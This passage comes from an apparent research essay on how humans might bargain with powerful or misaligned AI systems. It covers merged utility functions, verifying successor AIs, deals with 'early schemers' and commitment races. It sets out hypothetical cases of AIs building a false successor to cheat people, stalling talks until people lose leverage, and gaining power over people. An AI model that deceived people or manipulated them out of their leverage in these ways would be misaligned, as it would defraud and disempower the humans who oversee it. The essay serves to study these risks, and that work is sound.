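This would undermine the protection that voting rights gave poor people in Acemoglu and Robinson's account. Elections might continue while AIs drafted laws, advised politicians and ran the administration. People might try to use the state to protect their incomes, but the companies that profited from replacing them could use those profits to influence it.

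However, institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway was a democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it remained one. That is encouraging for people who want to establish protections before they need them. But Norway's government still needs its people to run the ministries and serve in the army, so its experience does not show what a government would do if it did not need them.

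*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. A slower process gives people more chances to interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that noticing the problem might not be enough, because people would find it harder to coordinate as they lost influence in one area after another.

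### Could the merged utility function be the binding agreement?

A treaty or law would leave the AIs with their old goals, and so with a reason to get around it. A merged utility function that included people would replace those goals. In the two-day example, the merged AI would give people 0.05 tomorrow because doing so would serve its own goal, even though they could no longer withhold anything. It would also judge any proposed change to its goal by its current goal, so it would have no reason to remove people from that goal.

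The agreement would hold only if nobody could renegotiate it. If the original AIs kept copies of themselves and control of enough power stations, they could later rewrite the merged AI and keep the 0.05 weight that people were due. To prevent this, they would have to hand over their assets completely, as in Dai's proposal. A powerful AI from outside might still force new terms on the merged AI. But the merged AI would bargain for everyone in its utility function, so people would keep their weight relative to the original members even if everyone lost some to the newcomer.

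People would also have to check that the AIs had built what they promised. Suppose the AIs offer a false successor that will give people 0.05 today and nothing tomorrow. Compared with the honest deal, the AIs gain 0.05 if people do not notice. If people notice in time and withhold consent, the AIs lose 0.3 but keep the 0.1 they would have given people, a net loss of 0.2. The AIs are therefore better off being honest if people have more than a one-in-five chance of catching them.

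This requirement is fairly modest, but people would have to meet it before giving up their leverage, because they could do nothing about a fraud they discovered afterward. If they could not inspect the successor at all, the AIs would have no reason to build an honest one.

A permanent weight also does not guarantee a permanent percentage of resources. With a weight of 0.45 and square-root utility, people would get 0.05 units tomorrow whether the AIs had 1 unit or 1,000, which is 5% of the total in the first case and 0.005% in the second. That amount might be enough to live on, but people who wanted to share in the growth would have to write that into the agreement. People's weight could also shrink later if the machine gave more weight to whoever made better predictions.

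Mistakes would be hard to correct. If the merged AI had a distorted idea of human welfare, people would need leverage to make it change, and by then they would have none. Permanent terms would protect people if the AIs later had second thoughts, but people would be unable to change those terms either.

### Proposals for deals with AI systems

Several writers have proposed that people make deals with AIs well before any merger. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers misaligned AIs that have little chance of taking over but could help people stop more dangerous AIs later. In return, people would promise the early AIs something they want.

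Here people are the stronger party, and the AI is the one that has to worry about a broken promise. Once it had helped, its makers could ignore it or switch it off. People would have to offer it more to make up for that risk. An AI that would help for a guaranteed reward of 1 would need an offer of at least 2 if it thought people were only 50% likely to keep their promise. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that people have so much control over an AI that it is also poorly placed to judge such an offer.

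The proposals differ in who would enforce the deal:

- AIs could have legal rights of their own, as Salib and Goldstein suggest, so that they could go to court.
- A trust or foundation could hold assets for them, with trustees who had a duty to act in their interests.
- Particular people could promise to honour the deal. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, describes a scheme that would suit AIs which trusted those people more than they trusted courts to rule for them in a new kind of case.

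A small reward would be easier to arrange than a large one. In an online discussion of such deals, one participant pointed out that a few people could make a credible offer without all of humanity agreeing to it. Another replied that a few people could hardly give AIs legal rights that nobody was likely to reverse, so a deal that gave AIs lasting power would probably need a government's support.

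*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends prioritizing deals that people can complete soon and that AIs can verify, so that neither side has to rely on a distant promise. This would work best with an AI that wanted something people could provide quickly. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* observes that a deal requires one side to want something and the other to know what it is. It is unclear what, if anything, today's AIs want.

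Keeping promises to early AIs would not make later AIs keep theirs. An AI much stronger than people could admire their honesty and still see no reason to repay it. The advice to complete deals quickly is more useful, both for promises people make to AIs and for promises AIs make to people. If people could verify a merged utility function before giving up their leverage, the AIs would have carried out the essential part of the deal as soon as they built it.

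### Would AIs wait before merging?

In the two-day example, the AIs give up 0.1 whether or not the deal is binding. If people went on cooperating in the meantime, the AIs could put off any deal until tomorrow, and people would get nothing on either day. By merging late, the AIs would lose some of the benefits of a merger, such as not having to guard against each other, but they would still gain by waiting if that loss was less than 0.1.

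People could respond by withholding consent as soon as the AIs stalled. The AIs would then lose 0.3 to save 0.1, so they would do better to negotiate. But people might not know that the AIs were stalling. *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation* (Dong, 2023) studies this problem between countries. A country growing stronger may disguise deliberate delays as unavoidable ones until power has shifted, and its rival may tolerate them because it does not want to start a war over a genuine delay.

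AIs would have a good excuse for delay, since designing and inspecting a joint successor could take a long time even if everyone was sincere. People who shut down the power grid too early would hurt themselves and might wreck an honest negotiation. People could reduce the risk of stalling by making their cooperation conditional on progress from the start. For example, they could demand 0.1 for cooperating today even if no merger has taken place. The AIs would then save nothing by waiting, though people would still lack protection tomorrow.

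The AIs might also disagree about whether to wait. The strongest AIs would have the most to gain from delay, but an AI that expected newer models to overtake it would want to settle its weight while it still had something to offer. People would have the same reason to prefer an early merger, and they and that AI might support each other's inclusion.

Uncertainty about who will end up strongest can be another reason to agree early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. On this basis, it challenges the common view that people should postpone lasting agreements until they know more and have had time to reflect.

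Suppose people and an AI each have an even chance of gaining control of everything, and each side's utility is the square root of its share. Without a deal, each expects a utility of 0.5. If they agree that the winner will give the loser a tenth of it, each expects about 0.63. Like the earlier insurance among AIs, the deal would work only if both sides bound themselves before they knew who had won.

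But binding commitments can also cause conflict if the parties make them in a hurry. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of the same resource. If neither can see the other's commitment until it has made its own, they may be stuck with demands that cannot both be met. People would face the same danger if they rushed to bind themselves to a demand before their leverage ran out. They would need to start talks early enough to agree on terms before committing, and to keep the power to withhold consent until they had inspected the result.
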